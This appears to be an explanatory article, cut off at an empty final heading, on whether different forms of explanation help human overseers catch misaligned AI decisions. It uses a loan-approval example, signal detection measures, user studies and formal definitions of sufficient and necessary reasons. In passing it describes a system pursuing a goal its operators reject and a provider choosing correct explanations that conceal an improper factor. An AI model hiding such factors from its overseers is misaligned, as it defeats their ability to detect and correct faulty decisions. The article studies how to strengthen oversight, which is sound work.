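# Which forms of explanation help people detect a misaligned AI decision

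## What must an overseer detect, and how is success measured?

Human oversight of an AI system means having people watch what the system does and step in when its output would cause harm. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate human activity that reduces the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and they measure its effectiveness by how much it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. The overseer must accept, reject or correct the system's decisions. An explanation often accompanies each decision, on the theory that people who can see why a system made a decision will more readily notice a bad one.

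An explanation of a loan approval can take several forms. A sufficient reason lists facts about the applicant that together guaranteed the approval, and a necessary reason lists facts that, if changed, could have reversed it. A minimal explanation includes nothing unnecessary. A contrastive explanation says why the system approved the loan rather than refusing it. Experiments can test whether any of these forms makes an overseer more likely to catch a bad decision, but how informative the results are depends on how the experiments define "bad" and "catch".

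### Mistakes and misaligned decisions

Suppose a loan officer reviews approvals recommended by an AI system. The bank wants to lend to people who can afford the repayments. In one file, the system recommends approval because it has read a monthly income of €3,100 as €31,000. This is a mistake by the system's own standard, since it would have refused the loan if it had read the income correctly. The officer can find the mistake by checking the payslip, with or without an explanation.

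In another file, every figure is correct. The applicant tends to pay late but always pays in the end, and customers like him bring in a good deal in penalty charges. The system favours them because its developers trained it on past loans scored by profit. The approval is a success by that standard, but the bank's managers would reject the standard if they saw it. The approval is therefore misaligned, meaning that it serves a goal, or rests on a factor, that the people responsible for the system would reject. Checking the payslip would not reveal this. A decision can be misaligned even when its outcome is unobjectionable. Suppose the system approves a wealthy applicant because of her postcode. A sound rule would also have approved her, so a test that scores only outcomes will count the officer's acceptance as correct.

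To judge the approval of the late payer, the officer needs to know both what drove the decision and what should have driven it. An explanation can help the officer learn what drove it if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the decision. What should have driven it has to come from law, bank policy or the officer's own judgement. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023), which proposes a tool for monitoring fairness, makes a related distinction between how well a system performs and whether its decision logic was appropriate.

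The standard may be in dispute. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, count unfair outputs as errors alongside inaccurate ones, and note that studying the detection of unfairness requires first choosing a standard of fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes a case where two parties might choose different standards. The provider of a system that selects job candidates tests fairness by setting minimum selection rates for minority groups, and it is unclear whether that test binds the overseer at the company that uses the system. Similarly, two loan officers with different standards could read the same faithful explanation and disagree about the application without either having missed anything.

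Some misalignment is also visible only across many decisions. A radiologist can correct one faulty report immediately, but Gaube and colleagues note that detecting unfairness between groups may require data on many decisions over days or weeks. Even a good explanation of one refusal will not show that the system refuses people from one district twice as often as people from another.

Most experiments test whether people catch mistakes. Researchers need a correct answer to score people against, so they ask about the fat content of a meal or the fair price of a used car. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people follow correct AI advice and resist incorrect advice. Twenty of them used lay participants, and seven used a simulated AI. Extending such results to misaligned decisions is an inference, though a reasonable one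 up to a point. In both situations the overseer has to depart from a recommendation that looks competent, and an officer who approves a decision based on a misread income will probably also approve one based on a hidden goal. But people in these experiments can usually check the answer against something other than the explanation. With a misaligned decision, the reason may be the only evidence, so explanations might matter more there than the experiments suggest.

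Help that makes people more accurate on other tasks may not help them detect deception. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) split hard questions into subtasks and gave people the parts on which a model had low confidence. On a small set of such questions, this raised human accuracy by 25 percentage points in a test of reading long texts and by 10 points in a test of factual search. It brought no gain on three sets of questions about deception. The researchers guess that the subtasks covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI was acting deceptively.

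### The measures

An overseer's review of an AI decision has four possible outcomes. The names below come from signal detection theory, a model of yes-or-no judgements on uncertain evidence. Here, the "signal" is a wrong AI decision.

| | Overseer rejects | Overseer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| AI decision is wrong | Hit | Miss (overreliance) |
| AI decision is right | False alarm (underreliance) | Correct acceptance |

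The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong decisions that the overseer catches. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of right decisions that the overseer wrongly rejects. Overreliance is 1 − H and underreliance is F. Neither rate means much alone, since an overseer who rejects every decision has a perfect hit rate. Yet of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported overreliance as such and only eight reported underreliance.

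Many of these studies also ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. This allows a finer measure called relative self-reliance, which is how often people keep their initial answer when it was right and the AI was wrong. It distinguishes people misled by the advice from people who would have made the same error without it. It can't be calculated when no initial answer is recorded, as when a loan officer sees the AI's recommendation on opening a file.

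Langer and colleagues propose signal detection theory as a framework for oversight in general because it separates sensitivity from response bias, whereas a hit rate mixes the two. Sensitivity is how well an overseer can tell wrong decisions from right ones. Response bias is how readily the overseer generally reports an error, given some sign of one. Characteristics of the task, the system or the person may affect either.

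The standard model, which Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, sets out in full, runs as follows. Every file leaves the officer with some degree of suspicion, which we can treat as a single number. It varies from file to file, even among files of the same kind, but on average it is higher when the AI is wrong. The model assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve for right decisions and another bell curve, of the same width but further along the scale, for wrong ones. The officer rejects whenever suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between them. Both follow from the two rates:

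d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.25) is about −0.67. A d′ of zero means the officer rejects wrong and right decisions at the same rate. A positive c means the officer leans towards acceptance, needing a good deal of suspicion before rejecting a decision.

The best threshold depends on how common AI errors are and on the relative costs of false alarms and misses. In Landy's derivation, an ideal observer reports a signal when the evidence favours one by a ratio greater than β. For the loan officer, β is the number of right decisions per wrong one, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss. The ideal criterion is c = ln β / d′. If the AI is right four times out of five, the officer's d′ is 0.67, and false alarms and misses cost the same, then β is 4 and the ideal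 c is about 2.1, which means accepting nearly everything. If approving a bad loan costs five times as much as refusing a good one, β falls to 0.8 and the ideal c to about −0.3, a slight lean towards rejection. Landy adds that people seem to set the threshold badly when the chance of a signal is far from 50%. This matters when applying experimental results in practice, because experimenters commonly make a quarter or more of the AI's answers wrong, while misaligned decisions in a working system may be far rarer.

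### How accuracy can rise while detection falls

In an invented example, a loan officer reviews 100 AI recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Without explanations, the officer rejects 10 of the wrong ones and 20 of the right ones. The table compares these results with the possible effects of two kinds of explanation, one that reassures the officer and one that exposes faults.

| | No explanation | Reassuring explanation | Fault-exposing explanation |
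|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions caught (of 20) | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Right decisions rejected (of 80) | 20 | 7 | 20 |
| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 70 | 78 | 75 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.67 | 0.68 | 1.35 |
| Criterion, c | 0.34 | 1.02 | 0.00 |
| Total cost, if a miss costs 5 and a false alarm 1 | 70 | 82 | 45 |

The reassuring explanation gives the highest accuracy, so it would look best in a study that reported only accuracy. However, the officer catches half as many wrong decisions as before. Sensitivity has hardly changed, but the officer's criterion has shifted toward accepting recommendations, whether right or wrong. This raises accuracy because most recommendations are right. An officer who accepted all 100 recommendations without reading the files would be even more accurate, making 80 correct decisions, but would catch no errors.

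Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found much the same pattern in a real experiment. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable or too high. The advice came from the language model GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the listings so that it was right on 75% of them. One group saw only the overall advice and answered correctly 61.8% of the time. Another group also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical data, with a written explanation for each verdict and for the overall advice. This group answered correctly 66.9% of the time. It followed correct advice more often (77.4% of the time, against 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%, against 43.8%). Using the formulas above, these pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.31 without the additions and 0.38 with them, while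 c rises from 0.31 to 0.56, so most of the change is in the readiness to accept advice.

The drop in errors caught is less certain than the rise in acceptance. Across the four versions of the display that Mishra and colleagues tested, the differences on wrong advice could have been due to chance. The separate verdicts lowered the override rate from 41.9% to 35.8%, which was statistically significant, while the written explanations lowered it from 40.0% to 37.7%, which was not. The experiment therefore shows that explanations raised accuracy with no sign of better detection, but not that they made people miss more errors. With every version, people scored below the 75% they would have reached by accepting all the advice.

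In a similar case, Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, on questions where the model had little confidence. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were correct and 5.3 points where they were wrong, and the latter was too small to distinguish from chance.

Response bias can also shift without changing accuracy, so the usual measures don't detect it. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, either alone or with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed reliably between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say a theme was present. Their criterion, c, shifted by an estimated −0.19 with a bare recommendation and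 −0.34 when the recommendation came with an explanation and signs of the AI's uncertainty. People who explored the evidence with the AI's help but saw no recommendation had roughly the same criterion as those who worked alone. A "hit" in this experiment is finding a theme, so the result bears only indirectly on catching an AI's errors. It is relevant to professional overseers, though, that people who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but did not differ in their criterion.

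### Why satisfaction, trust and prediction are poor substitutes

Asking people whether they liked an explanation is much easier than counting the errors they catch with it. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that ratings of confidence or understanding measure only users' opinions. Trust is also a poor measure because it is an attitude to the system as a whole, while overseers have to detect errors in individual files. Raees and Papangelis observe that a person may trust a system because it tends to agree with them, or may distrust it and have to rely on it anyway. The system's average record could justify the loan officer's trust without that trust helping the officer judge the late payer's file.

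Another common substitute is to test whether people can predict the AI's output from the explanation. These predictions can at least be scored as right or wrong. But an officer who has learned that the system favours late payers can predict its approvals perfectly and still sign every one. The test measures whether people know what drives the decisions, but not whether they compare that with what should drive them, or whether they would look at the explanation in routine work.

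Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested these substitutes directly in two online experiments, reported in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, each with a simulated AI's judgement of whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. "Inductive" explanations showed four other plates that the AI had classed as similar, while "deductive" explanations listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Participants who received explanations saw inductive ones in one half of the session and deductive ones in the other.

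In the first experiment, 183 participants were given the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide, which is the proxy task in the paper's title. They were right 64% of the time with both kinds of explanation. They trusted the AI slightly more when it gave inductive explanations (3.55 against 3.40 on a five-point scale), and 62% said they would rather work with that AI. From these results, a designer would choose the example plates or have no preference.

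In the second experiment, 102 people had to judge the fat content themselves. Eighteen worked without the AI, 19 saw only its recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with explanations. Among these 65, preferences were the reverse of those in the first experiment. Trust was higher with ingredient lists than with example plates (3.68 against 3.44), and 63% of participants preferred the lists. But when the AI was wrong, people reached the right answer 63% of the time with example plates and only 48% of the time with ingredient lists. When it was right, the rates were similar, at 78% and 81%. A designer who chose by trust and preference would have picked the explanation with which people caught fewer errors.

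Since each question had only two answers, the formulas apply here too. The pooled rates give a d′ of about 1.10 for the example plates and 0.83 for the ingredient lists, so the difference does not seem to be only a change in how readily people accepted the system's answers. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost identical set-ups and obtained the same main results. However, the participants were crowd workers making a low-stakes judgement with a simulated system, and the faults were misrecognised foods, which are mistakes in the sense used above. The experiment is good evidence that ratings and prediction scores can point to the wrong explanation, but weaker evidence that examples beat ingredient lists in other settings.

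The researchers also watched 11 people do the second task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the example plates, as people had in the prediction experiment, unlike those who had done the second task in silence. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking aloud made the participants think harder about the explanations. If so, loan officers who have to narrate their reviews for a study will review more carefully than they normally do at the bank.

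## What are sufficient, necessary, minimal and contrastive explanations?

A designer could show an overseer many kinds of explanation besides the example plates and ingredient lists in Buçinca and colleagues' experiments. Logicians have exactly defined several of these for classifiers, which are systems that use a list of facts about a case (its features) to assign it to one of a fixed set of classes.

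Suppose a bank's system approves a loan if the applicant has both a good repayment record and a high income, or if the applicant lives in a favoured postcode. It refuses everyone else. The bank's managers would endorse the use of record and income but reject the use of postcode. One approved applicant has a good record, a high income and a favoured postcode, so more than one explanation of her approval is correct.

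### Sufficient and necessary reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of facts about the case that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are, and that would no longer guarantee it if any fact were removed from the set. The applicant's postcode is a sufficient reason, because the system approves everyone who lives there. Her record and income together are another. Neither is enough alone. For example, the system would refuse someone with a good record, a low income and an ordinary postcode. Her record and postcode together also guarantee approval, but they are not a sufficient reason, because the postcode is enough without the record. The approval therefore has exactly two sufficient reasons, {record, income} and {postcode}.

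A necessary reason is a set of facts whose change can reverse the decision, again with no unneeded facts in the set. Moving the applicant to an ordinary postcode would not reverse the approval, because her record and income would still qualify her. Spoiling only her record would not reverse it either, because she would still have the postcode. To reverse the approval, her postcode must change along with either her record or her income, so the two necessary reasons are {record, postcode} and {income, postcode}.

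To put this formally, let F be the set of features and x any possible case, with xᵢ as the value of feature i. Let κ(x), pronounced "kappa of x", be the class that the system assigns to x. The actual case is v, and the decision to explain is c = κ(v). Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, define the two forms by these conditions on sets of features A and B within F:

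A guarantees the decision: for every x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in A, then κ(x) = c.

B can reverse the decision: for some x, xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside B, and κ(x) ≠ c.

A is a sufficient reason, or "abductive explanation", if it meets its condition and no smaller set within A does. B is a necessary reason, or "contrastive explanation", if it meets its own condition and no smaller set within B does. The applicant is (1, 1, 1), where 1 stands for a good record, a high income or a favoured postcode, in that order, and 0 for the opposite. The set {record, postcode} can reverse her approval because the system refuses the case (0, 1, 0), which has the same income.

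The "every x" condition is strict because it covers combinations of facts that no real applicant has, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of repayments. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) describes work on restricting the definitions to cases that can occur.

### How each form determines the other

Anyone with the full list of sufficient reasons can work out the necessary ones, and vice versa. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that each necessary reason is a minimal hitting set of the sufficient reasons. A hitting set shares at least one fact with every set on a list, and it is minimal if removing any of its facts would leave some set on the list unhit. To hit both {record, income} and {postcode}, a set must contain the postcode and either the record or the income, so the necessary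 reasons are {record, postcode} and {income, postcode}. The minimal hitting sets of those two are {postcode} and {record, income}, which are the original sufficient reasons.

Any change that reverses the decision must alter at least one fact in every sufficient reason, because a sufficient reason left intact would still guarantee the old decision. Conversely, if a set includes at least one fact from every sufficient reason, the facts outside the set do not contain a complete sufficient reason. They therefore do not guarantee the decision, so some change within the set will reverse it.

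Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, derive both lists from a single formula, the "complete reason" for the decision. For this applicant the formula is the approval rule itself, which has two equivalent versions:

(record and income) or postcode

(record or postcode) and (income or postcode)

The version that joins its parts with "or" lists the sufficient reasons, which are the alternative routes to approval, while the version that uses "and" lists the necessary reasons, which are the conditions every route meets.

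Because of the duality, a full list of either sufficient or necessary reasons mentions every fact that plays any part in the decision. But most tools show only one explanation, so its form can affect which facts the user sees. Both necessary reasons include the postcode, while the sufficient reason {record, income} omits it.

### Minimal does not mean shortest

A minimal explanation contains no unnecessary facts, but it need not be the shortest one. The explanation {record, income} is minimal because neither fact is enough alone, but {postcode} is shorter. A tool that searches for the shortest sufficient reason will always cite the postcode here, while a tool that accepts any minimal reason might cite either.

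The choice between minimal sufficient explanations can depend on something as arbitrary as the order of the columns in a database. A standard method starts with all the facts and checks them one by one, dropping each one if the remaining facts still guarantee the decision. If it checks the record first, it drops the record and then the income, leaving {postcode}. If it checks the postcode first, it drops only that, leaving {record, income}.

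Larger classifiers offer far more sufficient reasons to choose from. Darwiche and Ji counted the sufficient reasons for decisions by decision trees, which classify inputs through a branching series of tests. For a tree that recognises handwritten digits, they found an average of 1,833 sufficient reasons per decision, of which an average of 5.5 tied for shortest. These averages exclude decisions for which the computation ran out of time.

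Even a minimal explanation can be long. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva explained 3,755 decisions by small neural networks, using 21 datasets with between 7 and 60 features. The sufficient reasons contained 19.7 features on average, while the sets of features that had to change to reverse a decision contained 2.1. User studies often use "minimal" more loosely, for any short or partial explanation. Such an explanation may guarantee nothing, and an exact sufficient reason may be too long to count as minimal in that sense.

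### Different meanings of "necessary"

In everyday speech, calling a fact necessary suggests that the decision could not have happened without it. No single fact about the applicant was necessary in this sense, since she would still have got the loan if any one of the three had been missing. Researchers use the word in several technical senses, so a fact can be necessary to a decision in one sense but not in another.

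In Darwiche and Ji's sense, defined above, a necessary reason guarantees only that some change to its facts would reverse the decision. When every feature has only two values, each fact can change in only one way, so changing all the facts in a necessary reason always reverses the decision. With more values, it may not. Suppose the system records income as low, medium or high, and treats medium and high alike. {income, postcode} is still a necessary reason for the high earner's approval, because a low income and an ordinary postcode would have led to refusal. But a medium income and an ordinary postcode would still have led to approval. As Darwiche and Ji acknowledge, reversing the decision requires changing the facts "properly", and a necessary reason does not specify how.

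Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, use a stricter definition: the decision must change whenever every fact in the set changes and the rest stay the same, whatever the new values are. With three income levels, {record, postcode} meets this definition and {income, postcode} does not. Amgoud and Cooper argue that the weaker kind of reason is useless to a human user because it shows only that some change would work. This objection is fair for an applicant who wants to know how to get a different decision. It has less force for an overseer, who can learn from {income, postcode} that the postcode counts without knowing exactly which change of income would change the decision.

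The stricter kind of necessary reason also may not exist. Amgoud and Cooper give the example of a classifier that chooses an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. It chooses the beach on hot days, the mountains on mild days if the friend likes climbing or on freezing days if the friend likes skiing, and the cinema otherwise. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it chooses the cinema. A hot day would change that choice but a mild day would not, and a love of skiing would change it but a love of climbing would not. Changing both facts also leaves the choice unchanged for some values, so the choice has no necessary reason in the strict sense. In Darwiche and Ji's sense it has two, {temperature} and {activity}.

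Under another definition, which Amgoud and Cooper trace to earlier work by Darwiche and Hirth, a fact is necessary if it belongs to every sufficient reason. The applicant's two sufficient reasons share no facts, so nothing was necessary for her approval in this sense. An officer who reads that might wrongly conclude that the postcode made no difference. If her record had been bad, {postcode} would have been the only sufficient reason, and the postcode would have been necessary under all three definitions.

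Amgoud and Cooper use "sufficient reasons" to mean new facts that would lead to a different decision, as in "if her income had been $35,000, the bank would have approved the loan". These are closer to counterfactual explanations than to the sufficient reasons defined above.

### What exact explanations cost to compute

Marques-Silva notes that computers can quickly find one sufficient reason for some classifiers, including decision trees. Finding the shortest one is NP-hard even for decision trees, which means that, in the worst case, the time taken by every known method grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Necessary reasons are easier to find. Darwiche and Ji proved that a decision made by a tree has at most as many necessary reasons as the tree has end points that give a different class, whereas the number of shortest sufficient reasons can grow exponentially.

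The difference was large in their tests, which covered 13,963 decisions by decision trees and related classifiers and allowed 60 seconds for each computation.

| What the computer had to find | Decisions on which it ran out of time |
|---|---|
| All sufficient reasons | 2,222 |
| The shortest sufficient reasons | 37 |
| All necessary reasons | 19 |
| The shortest necessary reasons | 0 |

Amgoud and Cooper's strict necessary reasons are harder to compute. For a classifier in the form of a logical formula, checking whether a given set qualifies is fast if every feature has two values. If features can have more values, the check can require going through exponentially many combinations. Finding such a reason is NP-hard in either case.

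Marques-Silva warns against reading too much into such hardness results, because modern solvers often handle very large problems that are hard in theory. Recent timings partly support him. For tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva found a sufficient reason in 1.5 seconds on average and a necessary one in 0.8 seconds. But the neural networks they tested had at most 1,121 adjustable parameters, while large language models have billions. A language model can write "I approved this loan because of the income", but nobody has checked that explanation against every possible input.

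### Probability in place of a guarantee

Where an exact guarantee is out of reach, a designer can settle for a high probability. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, replace the two logical conditions with two proportions:

PS(c, y) = P(f(z) = y | c(z) = 1)

PN(c, y) = P(c(z) = 1 | f(z) = y)

Here z is a case drawn at random from a population the user chooses, f(z) is the system's decision on z, and y is the decision to explain. The condition c, such as "has a good record", equals 1 when the case meets it. The probability of sufficiency, PS, is the share of cases meeting c that receive y. The probability of necessity, PN, is the share of cases receiving y that meet c.

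The choice of population can change the answer. In the following invented example, half of all applicants have a good record and half have a high income. The favoured postcode covers 20% of applicants in one town and 80% in another. The three features are independent.

| Condition | PS, 20% town | PN, 20% town | PS, 80% town | PN, 80% town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured postcode | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
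| Good record and high income | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Good record | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.53 |

Watson and colleagues accept a condition as an explanation if its PS reaches a chosen threshold and no preferable condition, typically one with fewer parts, also reaches it. With a threshold of 0.9, a good record alone explains an approval in the 80% town. The system approves 90% of people with good records there, but mainly because most of them live in the favoured postcode. In the 20% town, the approval rule is the same, but the PS of a good record is well below the threshold.

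PN also differs from the necessary reasons defined earlier because it describes a population of approvals, while a necessary reason concerns one applicant. Judea Pearl has a causal measure with a similar name, which Watson and colleagues can reproduce in their framework. Pearl's measure is the probability that the decision would have gone the other way without the condition, among cases where the condition and the decision both occurred. For the postcode in the 20% town, Pearl's measure is 0.75, because only a quarter of the residents have the record and income to get a loan without the postcode, whereas PN is 0.50.

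These measures can describe existing tools. Anchors, a popular program that explains decisions with if-then rules, searches for conditions whose PS reaches a threshold. Watson and colleagues compared it with their own method, LENS, on 100 cases from a German credit dataset, with the threshold at 0.9. The rules from Anchors fell below the threshold in 14% of cases, while those from LENS never did. LENS achieves this by examining every possible subset of the features, which soon becomes impractical, since thirty features have more than a billion subsets. Watson and colleagues suggest grouping raw data into a few meaningful features. For example, they divided emails into parts such as sender, subject and first sentence.

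### Two meanings of "contrastive"

User studies use "contrastive" for two things. One is a change to the case that would flip the decision, such as "with a low income and an ordinary postcode, she would have been refused". The other is a comparison between the actual decision and a rival decision on the same case, called the foil, as in "why approve her rather than refer her to a senior officer?"

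The flipped case is a counterfactual explanation. It is more specific than a necessary reason because it gives the new values as well as the facts to change. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva also include the facts that must stay the same to guarantee the new decision. For example, suppose a system refuses a loan to an applicant with a good record, a low income and an ordinary postcode. A complete counterfactual of their kind is that with a high income she would get the loan wherever she lived, provided her record stayed good. Many counterfactual tools find only a single altered case with a different decision, and they may change far more than necessary. When Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva tested three such tools on tree ensembles, the tools changed an average of 2.3, 3.5 and 20.6 features, although about two were enough.

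The foil matters only when the system has more than two possible decisions, because with two there is only one alternative to ask about. Suppose the bank's system refers applicants who do not qualify for approval if their record is good, and refuses them if it is bad. A change to {income, postcode} would move our original applicant from approval to referral, and a change to {record, postcode} would move her to refusal. Both sets answer the general question "why not some other decision?", but only {income, postcode} answers "why not a referral?" Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues distinguish these questions, and cite a review in which Tim Miller argues that people usually have a particular alternative in mind.

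An explanation can compare a decision with a foil without changing the case. It might list which of the applicant's circumstances favour approval and which favour referral, and leave the officer to weigh them. The officer then judges two decisions against one file, whereas a flipped case adds a second, imaginary file. An experiment on one of these displays is therefore weak evidence about the other, even if both are called "contrastive".

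### The case for necessary reasons

Amgoud and Cooper argue that necessary reasons, where they exist, suit people better than other kinds of explanation, citing findings in cognitive science that people prefer short explanations. A strict necessary reason is short because it covers every possible new value at once. For example, when their outing classifier chooses the beach on a hot day, it is enough to say that the choice would have been different if the day had not been hot. Listing the alternatives would take one statement for a mild day and another for a freezing one, and their full list of ways to guarantee that the classifier doesn't choose the beach has eight entries.

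This argument rests on compactness, and Amgoud and Cooper did not test whether people catch more wrong decisions with necessary reasons. It favours necessary reasons over "sufficient reasons" that are new facts that would lead to a different decision, not the sufficient reasons defined here. The appeal to preference is also weak support, because people in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment preferred the explanations with which they caught fewer errors. A compact statement may also be easier to misread. An officer who sees "necessary: record, postcode" could think the approval depended on each of them, when the applicant could have lost either one and still got the loan.

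## When can a true explanation leave out the fault?

Under the loan rule used so far, the sufficient reason {record, income} for the applicant's approval is true but omits the postcode, the factor the bank's managers reject. An officer who reads "approved because of a good record and a high income" will find nothing to question. Either necessary reason would have shown the postcode.

Whether necessary reasons are safer depends on the rule. Suppose the system instead approves only applicants who have both a good record and a favoured postcode, and ignores income. The only sufficient reason for the same applicant's approval is now {record, postcode}, which exposes the fault. Changing either fact alone would reverse the approval, so {record} and {postcode} are separate necessary reasons. If a tool reports only {record}, the officer correctly learns that a bad record would have led to refusal,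 but not that the postcode mattered.

Under a third rule, which approves anyone with at least two of the three advantages, either form can omit the postcode.

| Approval rule | Sufficient reasons | Necessary reasons | Forms that can omit the postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Record and income) or postcode | {record, income}, {postcode} | {record, postcode}, {income, postcode} | Sufficient |
| Record and postcode | {record, postcode} | {record}, {postcode} | Necessary |
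| Any two of the three | {record, income}, {record, postcode}, {income, postcode} | {record, income}, {record, postcode}, {income, postcode} | Both |

### What each form must include

The duality between the two forms gives a general result. A factor appears in every necessary reason exactly when it is enough for the decision on its own. To prove this, call the factor t. If t is enough, {t} is a sufficient reason. Every necessary reason shares a fact with every sufficient reason, and the only fact it can share with {t} is t. Conversely, if t appears in every necessary reason, then {t} is a hitting set for the necessary reasons, and it is minimal because removing t leaves nothing. The minimal hitting sets of the necessary reasons are the sufficient reasons, so {t} is one of them. (The proof assumes that the system does not give everyone the same decision.)

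Likewise, a factor t appears in every sufficient reason exactly when changing t alone can reverse the decision. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) prove this without using the duality in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*. If the facts other than t guarantee the decision, some minimal set of them is a sufficient reason that omits t. If they don't, changing t alone can reverse the decision, and every sufficient reason must include t.

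A factor is therefore certain to appear, whichever form of explanation the tool uses, only if it is enough on its own to guarantee the decision and changing it alone can reverse the decision. It is then the only factor that plays any part, because any other sufficient reason would have to contain that factor plus something unnecessary. When a decision depends on two or more factors, each is missing from at least one correct explanation.

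Neither form is safer in all cases. Necessary reasons always expose an improper factor that is a separate route to approval, and sufficient reasons always expose one that is an extra requirement, but the overseer rarely knows which kind to expect. A provider could also conceal the postcode without falsifying anything, by setting its tool to prefer, among the many correct explanations, those that leave postcodes out.

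### A test for biased decisions

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, give a test for bias that uses all the sufficient reasons for a decision. It starts from a list of protected features that the system should not use, such as gender, ethnicity or zip code. A decision is biased if changing only the case's protected features could change the decision. Darwiche and Hirth prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains at least one protected feature.

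The protected feature need not be the same in every sufficient reason. In their example, a college admits applicants who have good grades and either passed the entrance exam, are male or come from a rich hometown. Bob is male, has good grades and comes from a rich hometown, but he did not pass the exam. His sufficient reasons are {grades, male} and {grades, rich hometown}. He would still have got in if he had lacked just one of the two protected features, but his admission is biased because the college would reject a woman from a poorer town with the same grades and exam result.

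A classifier is biased if it makes at least one biased decision. Darwiche and Hirth prove that a classifier is biased if and only if at least one of its decisions, biased or not, has a sufficient reason containing a protected feature. For example, a college admits Lisa, who has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. Her sufficient reasons are {grades, exam} and {grades, rich hometown}. Her admission is unbiased because her grades and exam result were enough. But since {grades, rich hometown} is also a sufficient reason, it follows that the college would treat some other applicants differently because of their hometowns.

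Under the original rule, the loan applicant is in the same position as Lisa. Together, these theorems and the duality show what an officer can conclude from a single explanation if the postcode is the only protected feature.

| Explanation shown | This decision | The system |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reason without the postcode | Unbiased | Unsettled |
| Sufficient reason with the postcode | Unsettled | Biased |
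| Necessary reason without the postcode | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Necessary reason with the postcode and other facts | Unbiased | Biased |
| Necessary reason with the postcode alone | Biased | Biased |

Leaving the postcode out of a necessary reason is more serious than leaving it out of a sufficient reason. A sufficient reason without the postcode proves that the applicant would have got the loan wherever she lived, so it can hide only a fault in how the system treats other people. A necessary reason without the postcode can hide a fault in her own case. Under the rule "record and postcode", {record} is a necessary reason for her approval, but it doesn't show that the approval also depended on her postcode.

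Passing the bias test does not show that a decision is aligned. The test covers only which decision each possible case would receive, not how the system reached it. Suppose the bank's program checks the postcode first and, if the postcode is favoured, approves the loan without reading the rest of the file. The approval then rests entirely on a factor the managers reject, but it passes the test because the applicant's record and income would also have been enough. The test also detects only improper factors that someone has listed. It would not flag the approval of the late payer who brings in penalty charges, because payment history is a proper factor for a bank to consider, and the managers object instead to the goal the system uses it for.

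The test can also go wrong if the list of sufficient reasons is incomplete. Darwiche and Hirth point out that some algorithms miss sufficient reasons. In a loan version of their example, a system approves citizens with a good record and non-citizens with a high income. A citizen with a good record and a high income has two sufficient reasons, {citizen, record} and {record, income}. A program that found only {citizen, record} would wrongly report that her approval was biased, since she would have got the loan whether or not she was a citizen. Darwiche and Hirth avoid the problem by computing the complete reason instead. This takes time proportional to the size of the classifier, provided someone has first translated it into a suitable logical circuit.

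### Relevant and necessary features

An overseer who already suspects the postcode can ask about it directly. Huang and colleagues define a feature as relevant to a decision if it appears in at least one sufficient reason, necessary if it appears in all of them, and irrelevant if it appears in none. Under the original loan rule, all three features are relevant to the applicant's approval. Under the rule "record and postcode", both of those features are necessary and income is irrelevant.

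To find out whether the postcode is necessary, a computer only has to check once whether all the other facts guarantee the decision. This check is quick for several kinds of classifier, including decision trees. Relevance is generally harder to establish, because the postcode might appear in any of a huge number of sufficient reasons. The problem is still manageable for decision trees, but Huang and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even for monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature's value never lowers the outcome. This is a problem for oversight, because overseers need to test for relevance to find out whether a system uses the postcode at all.

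### Importance scores

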